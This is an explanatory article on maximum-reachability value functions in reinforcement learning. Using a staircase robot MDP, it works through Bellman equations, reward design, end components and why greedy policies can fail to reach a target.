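# Maximum-reachability value functions in reinforcement learning

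## Markov decision processes and target sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them out and receiving numerical rewards. The task's designer chooses the rewards to express its goal. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from it, and a value function gives this value for every situation.

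For a task with a goal, the simplest reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If early and late rewards count equally, the value of a situation is then the probability of reaching the goal from it. The maximum-reachability value function gives, for each situation, the highest such probability that any behaviour can achieve. Working out how an agent behaves when it maximises this probability first requires a precise model of the agent's surroundings.

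### States, actions and transition probabilities

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with a robot on a grid. Each position is a state, and in each state the robot chooses an action, such as moving north or east. Actions can have random outcomes. "Move east" may take the robot one cell east, but with some probability its navigation fails and it ends up one cell north.

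An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A(s) available in each state s, and transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For each s and a, these probabilities sum to 1 over s′. Time steps are numbered from 0, and sₜ is the state at step t.

In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The modeller must therefore include in the state anything else that affects them, such as the robot's battery charge if it changes the chances of completing a move. Deadlines can be handled the same way. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, study systems that must reach a target within a fixed time, and they add the remaining time to the state.

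In reinforcement learning, P is unknown to the agent. In the usual setup, described in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026), the learner knows the states and actions and has a simulator that returns a random next state for any action it tries. Finding the best behaviour is a separate problem from learning, for which one can assume full knowledge of P.

A small MDP with one real decision shows most of what can happen. A robot is beside a staircase, and its charging station is on the far side. The robot can drive straight past the top of the stairs ("direct"), go round through a corridor ("detour"), or stay where it is ("wait"). The table gives all the transition probabilities.

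| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | direct | target | 0.9 |
| start | direct | dead end | 0.1 |
| start | detour | corridor 1 | 0.99 |
| start | detour | dead end | 0.01 |
| start | wait | start | 1 |
| corridor 1, 2, 3, 4 | go on | next corridor state | 1 |
| corridor 5 | go on | target | 1 |
| target | stay | target | 1 |
| dead end | stay | dead end | 1 |

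The dead end is the bottom of the stairs. Only the first step of the detour is risky. The robot then needs four steps to get from corridor 1 to corridor 5 and one more to reach the target, for a total of six.

### Policies

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it can use the whole history of states and actions so far, and it can be random, giving each available action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) starts from this general definition and then distinguishes two special kinds of policy. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A deterministic policy picks one action with probability 1 each time, and if it is also memoryless, π(s) is the action it picks in s.

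A policy can be memoryless without being deterministic, and vice versa. A policy that tosses a coin in the start state to choose between "direct" and "detour" is memoryless but random. The policy "wait three times, then go direct" is deterministic but depends on history, because the robot takes four actions in the start state and the last differs from the first three.

The example has infinitely many policies, since the robot could wait any number of times before moving. Only three are both memoryless and deterministic, because only the start state offers a choice. These three are enough to find the highest probability of reaching the target because, by a standard theorem, every finite MDP has a single memoryless deterministic policy that attains the highest probability from every state. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) lists this among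 known results and adds that such a policy and the probabilities can be computed in polynomial time. Several policies may be optimal, as Chang and Bansal point out, but the highest probability from each state is unique.

### Target sets, dead ends and hitting times

The target set T is the set of states the agent is meant to reach. In the example, T contains one state. We can treat target states as absorbing, which means that every action taken there leads back to the same state with probability 1. This doesn't change the probability of reaching T, because nothing that happens after the agent first gets there affects whether it has reached T.

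The hitting time τ is the first step at which the agent is in T. It is 0 if the agent starts in T and infinite if the agent never reaches T. Because transitions are random, τ is random too, and its distribution depends on the policy. A robot that always goes direct has τ = 1 with probability 0.9 and τ = ∞ with probability 0.1. If it waits three times first, τ = 4 with probability 0.9 and τ = ∞ with probability 0.1. If it always waits, τ = ∞ with probability 1.

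A dead end is a state from which the highest achievable probability of reaching the target is 0 (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*). A robot that always waits will never leave the start state of the example, but that state is not a dead end because other actions give the robot a chance of reaching the target. An agent may be able to move between dead ends. For example, if a door locks permanently between the agent and the target, two rooms on the agent's side are both dead ends, even though the agent can walk from one to the other.

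Much of the earlier work on planning assumed that there were no dead ends. The usual model required at least one policy that reaches the goal from every state with probability 1, and Kolobov and colleagues observe that the basic algorithms fail to converge when no such policy exists. Their examples of tasks that break the assumption include sending a rover to Mars and steering a robot through a building with staircases. They add that even checking whether a given MDP has dead ends can be hard.

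Some authors name a set of states to avoid and ask for the probability of reaching the target before that set. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, call the states to avoid the cemetery set. Making these states absorbing turns them into dead ends, so this is the same problem in different notation. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for a broad class of MDPs, including ones with continuous states. One of their conditions is that every policy based on the current state and the step number brings the process to the target or the cemetery set in finite time. The example fails this condition because of its "wait" action. A finite MDP has an optimal policy even without the condition, but actions like "wait" cause problems elsewhere in the theory.

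### Reward, return and value

The reward rₜ is a number that the agent receives at step t. The return G adds up the rewards of a whole run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally, and G is the undiscounted return. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for choosing γ below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task can go on forever, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards, which generally encourages the agent to reach its goals faster.

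An agent rewarded only for arriving in the target has rₜ = 1 at step t = τ and rₜ = 0 at every other step. The reward must come only once because the agent stays in the target forever. If it received a reward of 1 for each step there, every run that arrives would have an infinite undiscounted return. Any policy with a nonzero chance of arriving would then have an infinite expected return, so expected return could not distinguish good policies from bad ones among them. With a single reward, the return never exceeds 1, so discounting is not needed to keep it finite.

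A target first entered at step k is therefore worth γᵏ. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ = 0.99, where arriving in 15 steps earns 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 and arriving in 17 steps earns 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84. Palasamudram and colleagues and Chang and Bansal use the same convention, as does *SUN* (2026), a paper on how agents seek unfamiliar states. Some textbooks credit the reward to the step before arrival and so use γᵏ⁻¹. This divides the value of every state outside the target by γ but doesn't change how policies compare.

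A run that never reaches the target set earns 0. For γ below 1, this is consistent with the value of a late arrival, γᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as the number of steps k grows. At γ = 1, every run that arrives earns 1 however many steps it takes, so the value jumps from 1 to 0 for a run that never arrives.

The value function of a policy is its expected return from each state:

V^π(s) = the expected value of G when the agent starts in s and follows π.

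The expected value is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability. The action-value function also fixes the first action:

Q^π(s, a) = the expected value of G when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows π from then on.

V∗(s) is the highest V^π(s) that any policy achieves, and Q∗(s, a) is the highest Q^π(s, a). An agent does best by choosing the best first action and then acting optimally, so V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a) over the available actions a.

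The action "wait" and the policy "always wait" are easy to confuse in this notation. V^π(start) for the policy "always wait" is the return of a robot that never moves. Q∗(start, wait) is the return of a robot that waits for one step and then acts optimally, which could mean leaving at the next step.

In the example, the agent is rewarded only for arriving, and "direct" carries ten times the risk of "detour" but saves five steps. We need to determine how the agent trades risk against steps, and whether anything in the reward stops it from waiting.

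### The same problem in other fields

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage built a general theory of this problem for gambling in the 1960s, before it was studied in reinforcement learning. The gambler's fortune is the state, the stake is the action, a fixed larger fortune is the target and ruin is the dead end. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts their result that when each even-money bet is more likely to lose than to win, the gambler should play boldly, staking everything or just enough to reach the goal, whichever is less. Control engineers call the problem "reach-avoid", and Chatterjee and colleagues trace versions of it through air traffic control, retirement funds that must reach a comfortable level, and the risk of ruin for insurers. Researchers in automated planning call it MAXPROB. In program verification it is called probabilistic reachability, and the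 target is often a failure, so the aim is to find the highest probability that the system can fail. In *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning*, Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) found that the planning and verification communities had developed their methods largely independently, although both worked with MDPs and were computing the same probability.

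## How a reward for reaching the target becomes a probability

Planners and verification researchers compute the probability of reaching a target set. A reinforcement-learning agent solves the same problem by maximising its sum of rewards if it receives 1 on first entering the set and 0 at every other step. The undiscounted value of any policy is then exactly its probability of ever reaching the target.

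### Proof of the identity

For any policy π and start state s, the agent's only reward is 1 at the hitting time τ, so the undiscounted return G is 1 on runs that reach the target and 0 on all others.

A function that is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise is the indicator function of that event, so G is the indicator of the event that τ is finite. The expected value of an indicator is the probability of its event, because 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Hence

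V^π(s) = E[G] = P(τ < ∞),

where both E and P refer to runs that start in s and follow π.

The argument doesn't depend on how π chooses its actions, so the identity also holds for randomized and history-dependent policies. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) states it in this generality and calls it a standard property. The paper gives the reward on the transition into the target T, so a run that starts in T collects nothing, and the paper has to exclude that case. If the reward is given at the first state in T instead, such a run collects 1, which is the correct probability.

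The expected sum of the rewards up to step n is the probability of having arrived by step n, which never decreases as n grows and has P(τ < ∞) as its limit. Chatterjee and colleagues prove the identity by taking this limit, using the monotone convergence theorem, which lets them swap a limit and an expected value when the quantities never decrease. Suppose, for example, that the robot in the start state tosses a fair coin at each step, goes direct on heads and waits on tails. Its probability of having arrived by step n is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which is below 0.9 for every n but converges to the policy's value of 0.9.

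Other rewards can represent the same event. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014) uses expressions made of indicator functions to mark the runs that reach the target while staying in a safe set. If there is a deadline N and the target is absorbing, a single reward at step N is enough. Hoshino and Nakahira prove that, under these conditions, a run has reached the target by step N exactly when it is in the target at step N.

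Each policy's value equals its probability of reaching the target, so the highest value equals the highest probability, and the same policies attain both. V∗ is therefore the maximum-reachability value function.

### The Bellman equations

For a memoryless policy, the probability satisfies a recursion. Outside the target, the agent collects nothing now, picks action a with probability π(a | s), and moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). From there its chance of arriving is V^π(s′). Averaging over both random choices gives

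V^π(s) = 1 if s is in T,

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) otherwise.

These are linear equations, one per state, but they don't always determine the probability. For the policy "always wait", the equation at the start state is V(start) = V(start), which any number satisfies. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the standard remedy, which is to use a graph search to find the states from which the policy cannot reach the target and set their values to 0. The remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

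Suppose the robot picks each of its three actions with probability 1/3 whenever it is in the start state. The corridor states have value 1, since the robot always reaches the target from them, and the dead end has value 0. So V(start) = (0.9 + 0.99 + V(start)) / 3, which gives 0.945. A robot that picks "direct" or "detour" with probability 1/2 each has the same value, because waiting doesn't affect the chance of arriving.

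The Bellman optimality equation replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

V∗(s) = 1 if s is in T,

V∗(s) = 0 if s is a dead end,

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) otherwise.

The last line holds because V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a), and outside the target Q∗(s, a) is the average of V∗(s′) over the possible next states. Chatterjee and colleagues derive this equation with the cemetery set in place of the dead ends. They prove that V∗ is its smallest non-negative solution in the MDPs they study, and this also holds in every finite MDP.

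In the example,

Q∗(start, direct) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9,

Q∗(start, detour) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99,

Q∗(start, wait) = V∗(start).

So V∗(start) = max(0.9, 0.99, V∗(start)). Any number from 0.99 to 1 satisfies this equation, but the robot can reach the target only by taking one of the two moving actions, so the true value is 0.99. "Wait" then ties with "detour", so an agent that picks the highest-valued action may keep waiting.

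Chatterjee and colleagues also show how to approach V∗ from below. Their method starts with a value of 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After n rounds, each state's value is the highest probability of reaching the target from there within n steps. The value of the robot's start state is 0 at first, 0.9 after rounds 1 to 5, and 0.99 from round 6 onwards, because six steps are enough for the detour.

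### Changing the reward

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies every value by that constant and changes nothing else. With a reward of 10, "direct" is worth 9 and "detour" 9.9.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, because runs differ in length. Chatterjee and colleagues start from a reward of 1 in the target, −1 in the cemetery set and 0 at every other step, then add 1 to each. The agent now earns 2 in the target, 0 in the cemetery set and 1 at every other step, so it does best by staying out of both sets for as long as it can.

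Before the constant is added, a penalty for failure does no harm if every run ends in either arrival or failure. Suppose arrival gives a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −c. If p is the probability of arriving, the expected return is p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c, so maximising it maximises p. Chatterjee and colleagues assume for this result that every run ends, but the robot can wait forever. The detour has an expected return of 0.99 − 0.01c, and waiting forever has a return of 0. When c is above 99, the best policy is therefore never to move, so a large penalty meant to make the robot careful on the stairs keeps it from ever charging.

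When parts of the target T have different rewards, each successful run earns only the reward wᵢ of the part i where it first enters T, so the expected return is the sum over i of wᵢ times the probability of first entering at part i. Suppose there is a second charging station at the bottom of the stairs, with a reward of 2. The robot is now certain to reach a station by either route, but "direct" is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 and "detour" only 0.99 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, so the robot prefers "direct", the route on which it is more likely to fall.

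Conversely, ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* turns rewards into probabilities for any MDP with a discount factor γ below 1. It rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and adds two absorbing states, success and failure. After an action with reward r, the process continues as before with probability γ, jumps to success with probability (1 − γ)r, and jumps to failure with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r). With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.3, these probabilities are 0.99, 0.003 and 0.007. The probability of entering the success state at step h is (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹ times the expected reward at step h − 1 of the original process. Summing over h gives 1 − γ times the original discounted return. So maximising a discounted return is always equivalent to maximising the probability of reaching a target, though the target is artificial.

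### Rewards on every visit and costs for every step

Many tasks pay the agent for every step it spends in the target and let it leave again. De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025), in *Controlling the Low-Temperature Ising Model Using Spatiotemporal Markov Decision Theory*, work out what this measures. For a memoryless deterministic policy, one target state and a discount factor γ, the value from any other state is

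E[γ^τ] / (1 − E[γ^ρ]).

Here ρ is the number of steps between consecutive visits to the target. The numerator is the discounted value of the first arrival, and dividing by the denominator adds the value of all later visits. If the target is absorbing, ρ is always 1 and the value is E[γ^τ] / (1 − γ), which ranks policies the same way as a single discounted reward on first arrival.

If the agent can leave the target after reaching it, rewarding every visit can change the ranking. Suppose the detour leads to a different, faulty station, which tips the robot into the dead end after one step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward for every visit, "direct" is worth 0.9 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 89.1, and "detour" is worth 0.99 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.93. With a single reward for arriving, the values would be 0.89 and 0.93, and the robot would take the detour.

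Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy that takes the goal as an input and learns to reach many different goals. It often gives a reward for every visit to the goal, so the best behaviour is to reach the goal and stay there for as long as possible, as ICLR Blogposts points out. ICLR Blogposts also describes the objective as maximising the probability of reaching the goal, which is only loosely true. The value multiplied by 1 − γ is the probability of being at the goal at a random time, where time t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. If γ is close to 1, this probability is almost 0 for an agent that is certain to pass through the goal once but never returns.

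A penalty for each step also stops the value from equaling the probability of reaching the target. If the robot receives a penalty of c per step until it reaches the target or the dead end, "direct" is worth 0.9 − c and "detour" 0.99 − 5.95c, so "direct" is better once c exceeds 1/55. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, object to rewards that mix arrival with other terms because the resulting value has no clear meaning. A discount factor below 1 also makes the value depend on the time of arrival.

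### The maximum over time instead of the sum

When every visit to T earns a reward, the return counts repeat visits. Using the largest reward in the run instead of the sum avoids this. If each state in T has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, the maximum is 1 for a run that enters T, however many times, and 0 for any other run. The average of this maximum over runs is again the probability of reaching T, even if T is not absorbing.

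Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a value function φ in this way. Their set is one of safety violations, so the agent wants φ to be small, but the mathematics is the same. Writing 1_T(s) for the indicator of T, they prove the recursion

φ(s) = max{1_T(s), E[φ(s′)]}.

In the target, the indicator is 1 and no probability exceeds 1, so φ is 1. Elsewhere, the indicator is 0, so the maximum is the average over next states. These are the equations for V^π given above.

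The recursion works only because the indicator is always 0 or 1. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows what goes wrong with other rewards. An agent receives 6 at its first step. Its second reward is 12 or 0 under one policy and 9 or 7 under another, with equal probability in each case. The average maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the first policy and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the second. The recursion averages the second reward before comparing it with 6, so it gives max(6, 6) = 6 for the first policy and max(6, 8) = 8 for the second, and it picks the wrong one. In general, when there is any randomness, such a recursion gives only a lower bound on the average maximum. Veviurko and colleagues fix this by adding to the state a variable that tracks the largest reward so far.

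Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, uses a maximum or minimum over time. The engineer chooses a function on the states that is negative inside the target and positive outside, such as the signed distance to the target's edge. The value of a state is the smallest number this function takes along the best trajectory from that state. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) uses a second function to mark failure states, and the value is at most 0 exactly when some sequence of controls reaches the target without failing first. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch et al., 2025) uses the opposite sign, so a positive value means success.

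In both versions, the sign of the value gives the answer to a yes-or-no question for a system without randomness. The size of the value measures how far inside the target the trajectory gets, or by how much it misses. Neither is a probability, and averaging over random runs doesn't produce one. Suppose the robot starts 5 metres from the station. If it fails on the direct route, it falls 0.4 metres from the station, and if it fails on the detour, it never gets closer than 5 metres. Counting arrival as distance 0, the average closest approach is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 metres for "direct" and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 metres for "detour". By this measure "direct" is better, although it fails ten times as often. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) consider such averages of little use for constraints that the agent must never violate, and use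 the indicator function instead to get a meaningful value under randomness.

Pan and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their function is positive outside the target, where it may vary, and equals −M everywhere inside the target. They prove that if the resulting discounted value is negative, its absolute value divided by M is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely.

If an agent receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the target and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards is exactly the probability of reaching the target. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) describes reachability objectives as fundamentally non-additive and so at odds with ordinary reinforcement learning, which is right for distance-like values but too strong for this probability.

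Distance-like functions help in practice because an indicator gives the agent no information until it first reaches the target. Learning with maxima instead of sums can also help when the agent rarely reaches the target. Veviurko and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states in which entering the last state earned 1 and entering one intermediate state earned less. They randomly skipped up to 90% of the updates for moves into the last state. When they skipped many of these updates, learning with maxima found the best policy much sooner than learning with sums.

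### Why one fixed action per state is enough

The optimality equation gives the highest probability of reaching the target, but it does not show that a simple policy attains it. In a finite MDP, some memoryless deterministic policy attains it from every state, and the proof uses the corresponding result for discounted rewards.

For any discount factor γ below 1, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal from every state, a standard result that de Jongh and colleagues also use. An agent that always takes a best-valued action loses no value at any step, and whatever it has left to collect after n steps is worth at most γⁿ now. This bound shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the agent collects the full value. The argument fails for γ = 1 because the bound stays at 1. For example, a robot that always waits can take a best-valued action at every step and never collect the reward.

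Take an infinite sequence of discount factors approaching 1, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on. Each has an optimal memoryless deterministic policy. A finite MDP has only finitely many such policies, so at least one policy π must be optimal for infinitely many of the discount factors. The example has three such policies, of which "direct" is optimal at 0.9 and "detour" at all the other discount factors in the sequence.

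For each discount factor γ at which π is optimal, the expected value of γ^τ is at least as high under π as under any other policy σ, however complicated, where γ^τ counts as 0 for a run that never reaches the target. As γ approaches 1, γ^τ approaches 1 on every run that reaches the target and stays at 0 on the rest, so its expected value under each policy approaches that policy's probability of reaching the target. The inequality still holds in the limit, so π reaches the target with at least as high a probability as σ from every state.

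Finiteness also guarantees a best policy, since one can compare all the candidates. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses this to replace a least upper bound over policies with a maximum. With infinitely many states there may be no best policy. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and in state n the agent can climb to state n + 1 or jump. A jump reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise ends in a dead end. The agent can get as close to probability 1 as it likes by climbing further before it jumps, but if it climbs forever it never reaches the target. Memoryless deterministic policies still come arbitrarily close to the least upper bound in any MDP with countably many states, a theorem that *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) credits to Donald Ornstein in 1969.

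The result also assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities when it chooses its policy. Arming and colleagues study agents that have only a probability distribution over the possible values of these probabilities and want to maximize their average chance of reaching the target. Memoryless policies are then no longer sufficient, because the history of a run contains evidence about the true values.

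## Why choosing the best-valued action can fail to reach the target

An agent that knows V∗ can compute Q∗(s, a) for every action and follow a greedy policy, which always takes an action with the highest value. Every greedy policy is optimal when the discount factor is below 1, but when it is 1, a greedy policy may never reach the target.

In the staircase example, "wait" ties with "detour" at 0.99, so a greedy robot may do either at each step. It arrives with probability 0.99 if it always takes the detour and with probability 0 if it always waits. If it tosses a fair coin once, takes the detour on heads and waits forever on tails, it arrives with probability 0.495. But if it chooses independently at each step, waiting with probability 0.999, it is certain to leave the start state eventually, so it arrives with probability 0.99.

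The tie doesn't depend on the numbers in the example, because waiting leaves the robot with the same options and V∗ measures only its best chance of eventually reaching the target. A chess program can shuffle its pieces back and forth in a won position for the same reason.

A second difficulty arises before the robot chooses any action. The start state's equation, V = max(0.9, 0.99, V), also has solutions above 0.99, so solving the optimality equation may produce the wrong value function.

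### The true value is the least solution

F denotes the operation that turns a function V on the states into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, without the separate line for dead ends. A solution is a function with FV = V. If U ≥ V in every state, then FU ≥ FV in every state, because raising numbers never lowers their average or maximum.

The iteration from below starts with V₀, which is 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and produces V₁, V₂ and so on. Vₙ(s) is the highest probability of reaching the target from s within n steps, so it never decreases as n grows and never exceeds V∗(s). For any policy π, the probability of reaching the target from s within n steps is at most Vₙ(s) and approaches V^π(s) as n grows. The limit of Vₙ(s) is therefore at least V^π(s) for every π, so it equals V∗(s).

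Let U be any non-negative solution. U is 1 on the target and at least 0 elsewhere, so U ≥ V₀. Applying F to both sides gives U = FU ≥ FV₀ = V₁, and repeating this gives U ≥ Vₙ for every n. Hence U ≥ V∗. Since V∗ is also a solution, it is the least one.

The argument doesn't require identifying dead ends in advance, because the iteration leaves their values at 0. The iteration must start from below, however, because initialising the start state's value to 1 would give max(0.9, 0.99, 1) = 1 in every round. Brožek (2011), in *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games*, uses the same characterisation for MDPs with infinitely many states and an opponent who tries to keep the agent from the target, with a minimum replacing the maximum in the opponent's states.

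*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) reduces the difficulty to a single state in which the agent can stay at no cost or stop at a cost of b. The equation for the lowest cost is J = min(J, b), and every number up to b solves it. If b is negative, stopping earns a reward of −b, and the agent is in the same position as the robot. The true cost is b, the largest solution, which corresponds to the smallest reward. Iteration converges to b if it starts above b, but stays at its starting value if it starts below b.

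### End components

"Wait" is the simplest example of a structure called an end component. In the definition that Brázdil and colleagues use, an end component is a non-empty set C of states, together with at least one chosen action for each of them, that meets two conditions:

- each chosen action leads only to states in C;
- from any state in C, the agent can get to any other state in C using only chosen actions.

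An agent inside an end component can stay there forever. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so each state belongs to at most one maximal end component.

The example has three end components: the start state with "wait", the target with "stay" and the dead end with "stay". The corridor states belong to none, since the robot can only pass through them. An end component can also involve movement. If the robot could also back into a hall from the start state and return, the start state and the hall would form one end component, and the robot could drive between them forever.

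Under any policy in a finite MDP, a run eventually stays inside one end component with probability 1. If a run takes an action in some state infinitely often, then with probability 1 it also visits each of that action's possible next states infinitely often. The actions that a run takes infinitely often, and the states in which it takes them, therefore form an end component. So a run that avoids the target and the dead ends forever settles with probability 1 in an end component among the remaining states, which are called non-terminal.

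Palasamudram and colleagues call the chosen actions of an end component staying actions and any other action available in its states an exit action. The agent can travel between any two states of an end component with certainty, so V∗ is the same in all of them. A staying action leads only to states in the component, so its value is also V∗. Every staying action is therefore among the best-valued actions in its state, and a policy that takes only staying actions is greedy in the component but never leaves it.

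End components also produce the extra solutions. Suppose we start with V∗ and raise its values to 1 on an end component C of non-terminal states. Applying F keeps C at 1, because the staying actions lead only to states with value 1. It also lowers no other state's value, because the raised function is nowhere below V∗. Applying F repeatedly therefore gives a sequence of functions that never decreases and never exceeds 1. Its limit is a solution that equals 1 on C, which is wrong if V∗ is below 1 there. In the example, this solution gives the start state a value of 1.

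### What holds without end components

Suppose no end component lies among the non-terminal states. Then every run reaches the target or a dead end with probability 1, whatever the policy. Let U be any solution that is 0 at the dead ends, and let π be a greedy policy for U. Since π always takes an action that attains the maximum, the average of U over the agent's possible states stays the same from one step to the next:

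U(s) = E[U(sₜ)] for every t.

As t grows, the run ends in the target, where U is 1, or in a dead end, where U is 0, so the right-hand side converges to the probability of reaching the target. Hence U(s) = V^π(s), which is at most V∗(s). Since V∗ is also the least solution, U = V∗. The solution is therefore unique, and every greedy policy is optimal.

Chang and Bansal also show how fast the iteration converges. They divide the error in each state's value by the longest expected time that any policy can take to reach a terminal state from there. If M is the largest of these times, one application of F multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/M. Without "wait", the robot's longest expected time is that of the detour, 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95 steps, so each application of F reduces the largest scaled error by at least a sixth. With "wait", M is infinite and the factor is 1, so the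 bound doesn't guarantee any progress.

Convergence from any starting function is useful because it allows iteration from above as well as from below. According to *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), both sequences converge to the true value in finite MDPs without such end components. Palasamudram and colleagues give a small example with an end component in which the lower bound settles at 0.5 and the upper bound stays at 1.

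### Choosing among tied actions, or merging states

An MDP with end components still has an optimal greedy policy. Target states have rank 0, and any other state has rank k + 1 if it has no lower rank and one of its best-valued actions has a positive probability of leading to a state of rank k. The agent can follow an optimal policy by always taking a best-valued action that can lead to a state of lower rank. Every state with a positive value has a rank, because some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal, and such a policy uses only best-valued actions and can reach the target from that state.

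If the agent always takes a best-valued action that can lower the rank, its chance of reaching the target within as many steps as there are states has a positive lower bound across all states of positive value. The agent therefore cannot stay among the non-terminal states forever, so the argument for MDPs without end components applies to this policy and shows that it is optimal. In the example, corridor 5 has rank 1 and corridor 1 has rank 5, so the start state has rank 6. "Direct" could lead to rank 0 but is not a best-valued action, and "wait" leads only back to rank 6, so the robot takes the detour.

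Another repair is to merge the states of each end component of the MDP into a single state that offers only the exit actions. V∗ is the same throughout an end component, so merging changes no state's value. In the example, the merged state has the equation V = max(0.9, 0.99), which has one solution. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) first merges all states of value 0 into one sink and all states of the highest value into another, then merges each remaining maximal end component. The running time of this merging grows more slowly than the square of the MDP's size. To carry out the resulting policy in the original MDP, the agent travels inside the end component to the state that has the chosen exit action, then takes that action. Algorithms for checking probabilistic systems rely on this merging.

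Kolobov and colleagues describe a planning method that can start from any guess. It applies F until the function stops changing, which may happen at a wrong solution. It then draws the graph of all the best-valued actions under that solution and looks for traps, which are regions those actions never lead out of. For example, if the start state's value is 1, "wait" is its only best-valued action, since the others are worth 0.9 and 0.99, so the graph has a loop with no way out. Lowering the value to that of the best exit, 0.99, removes the trap. Kolobov and colleagues show that alternating between applying F and removing traps always leads to the true probabilities.

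### Preserving value and cashing it in

Dubins and Savage addressed this problem in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. They concluded that an optimal plan must never give up value and must eventually turn the value it holds into a win.

Both conditions come from following V∗(sₜ) along a run. Its average, E[V∗(sₜ)], starts at V∗(s) and never rises, because no action is worth more than the best one. At step t it consists of the probability of having arrived, since V∗ is 1 in the target, plus the value of the states that the agent occupies in the runs that have not arrived. Taking limits gives

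V∗(s) − V^π(s) = (V∗(s) − lim E[V∗(sₜ)]) + lim E[V∗(sₜ) × 1(τ > t)],

where 1(τ > t) is 1 if the agent has not arrived by step t and 0 otherwise. The first term on the right is the value that π loses by taking actions that are not best-valued. The last is the value that π keeps but never collects. Neither can be negative, so π is optimal exactly when both are 0.

*Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023) proves the corresponding theorem for all non-negative rewards. A policy is thrifty if it loses no value and equalizing if it leaves none uncollected. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* credits these conditions to Dubins and Savage and to Arie Hordijk, and calls actions that preserve value "conserving". Dubins and Savage worked with a version of probability theory in which probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal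 Strategies* (1972) carries their result over to the standard theory and adds conditions for a policy to be nearly optimal.

The table splits the start state's value of 0.99 in this way for four policies. Under the last policy, the robot tosses a fair coin once, then goes direct on heads and waits forever on tails.

| Policy | Probability of arriving | Value lost through worse actions | Value never collected |
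|---|---|---|---|
| always detour | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| always direct | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| always wait | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| coin: direct or wait forever | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.495 |

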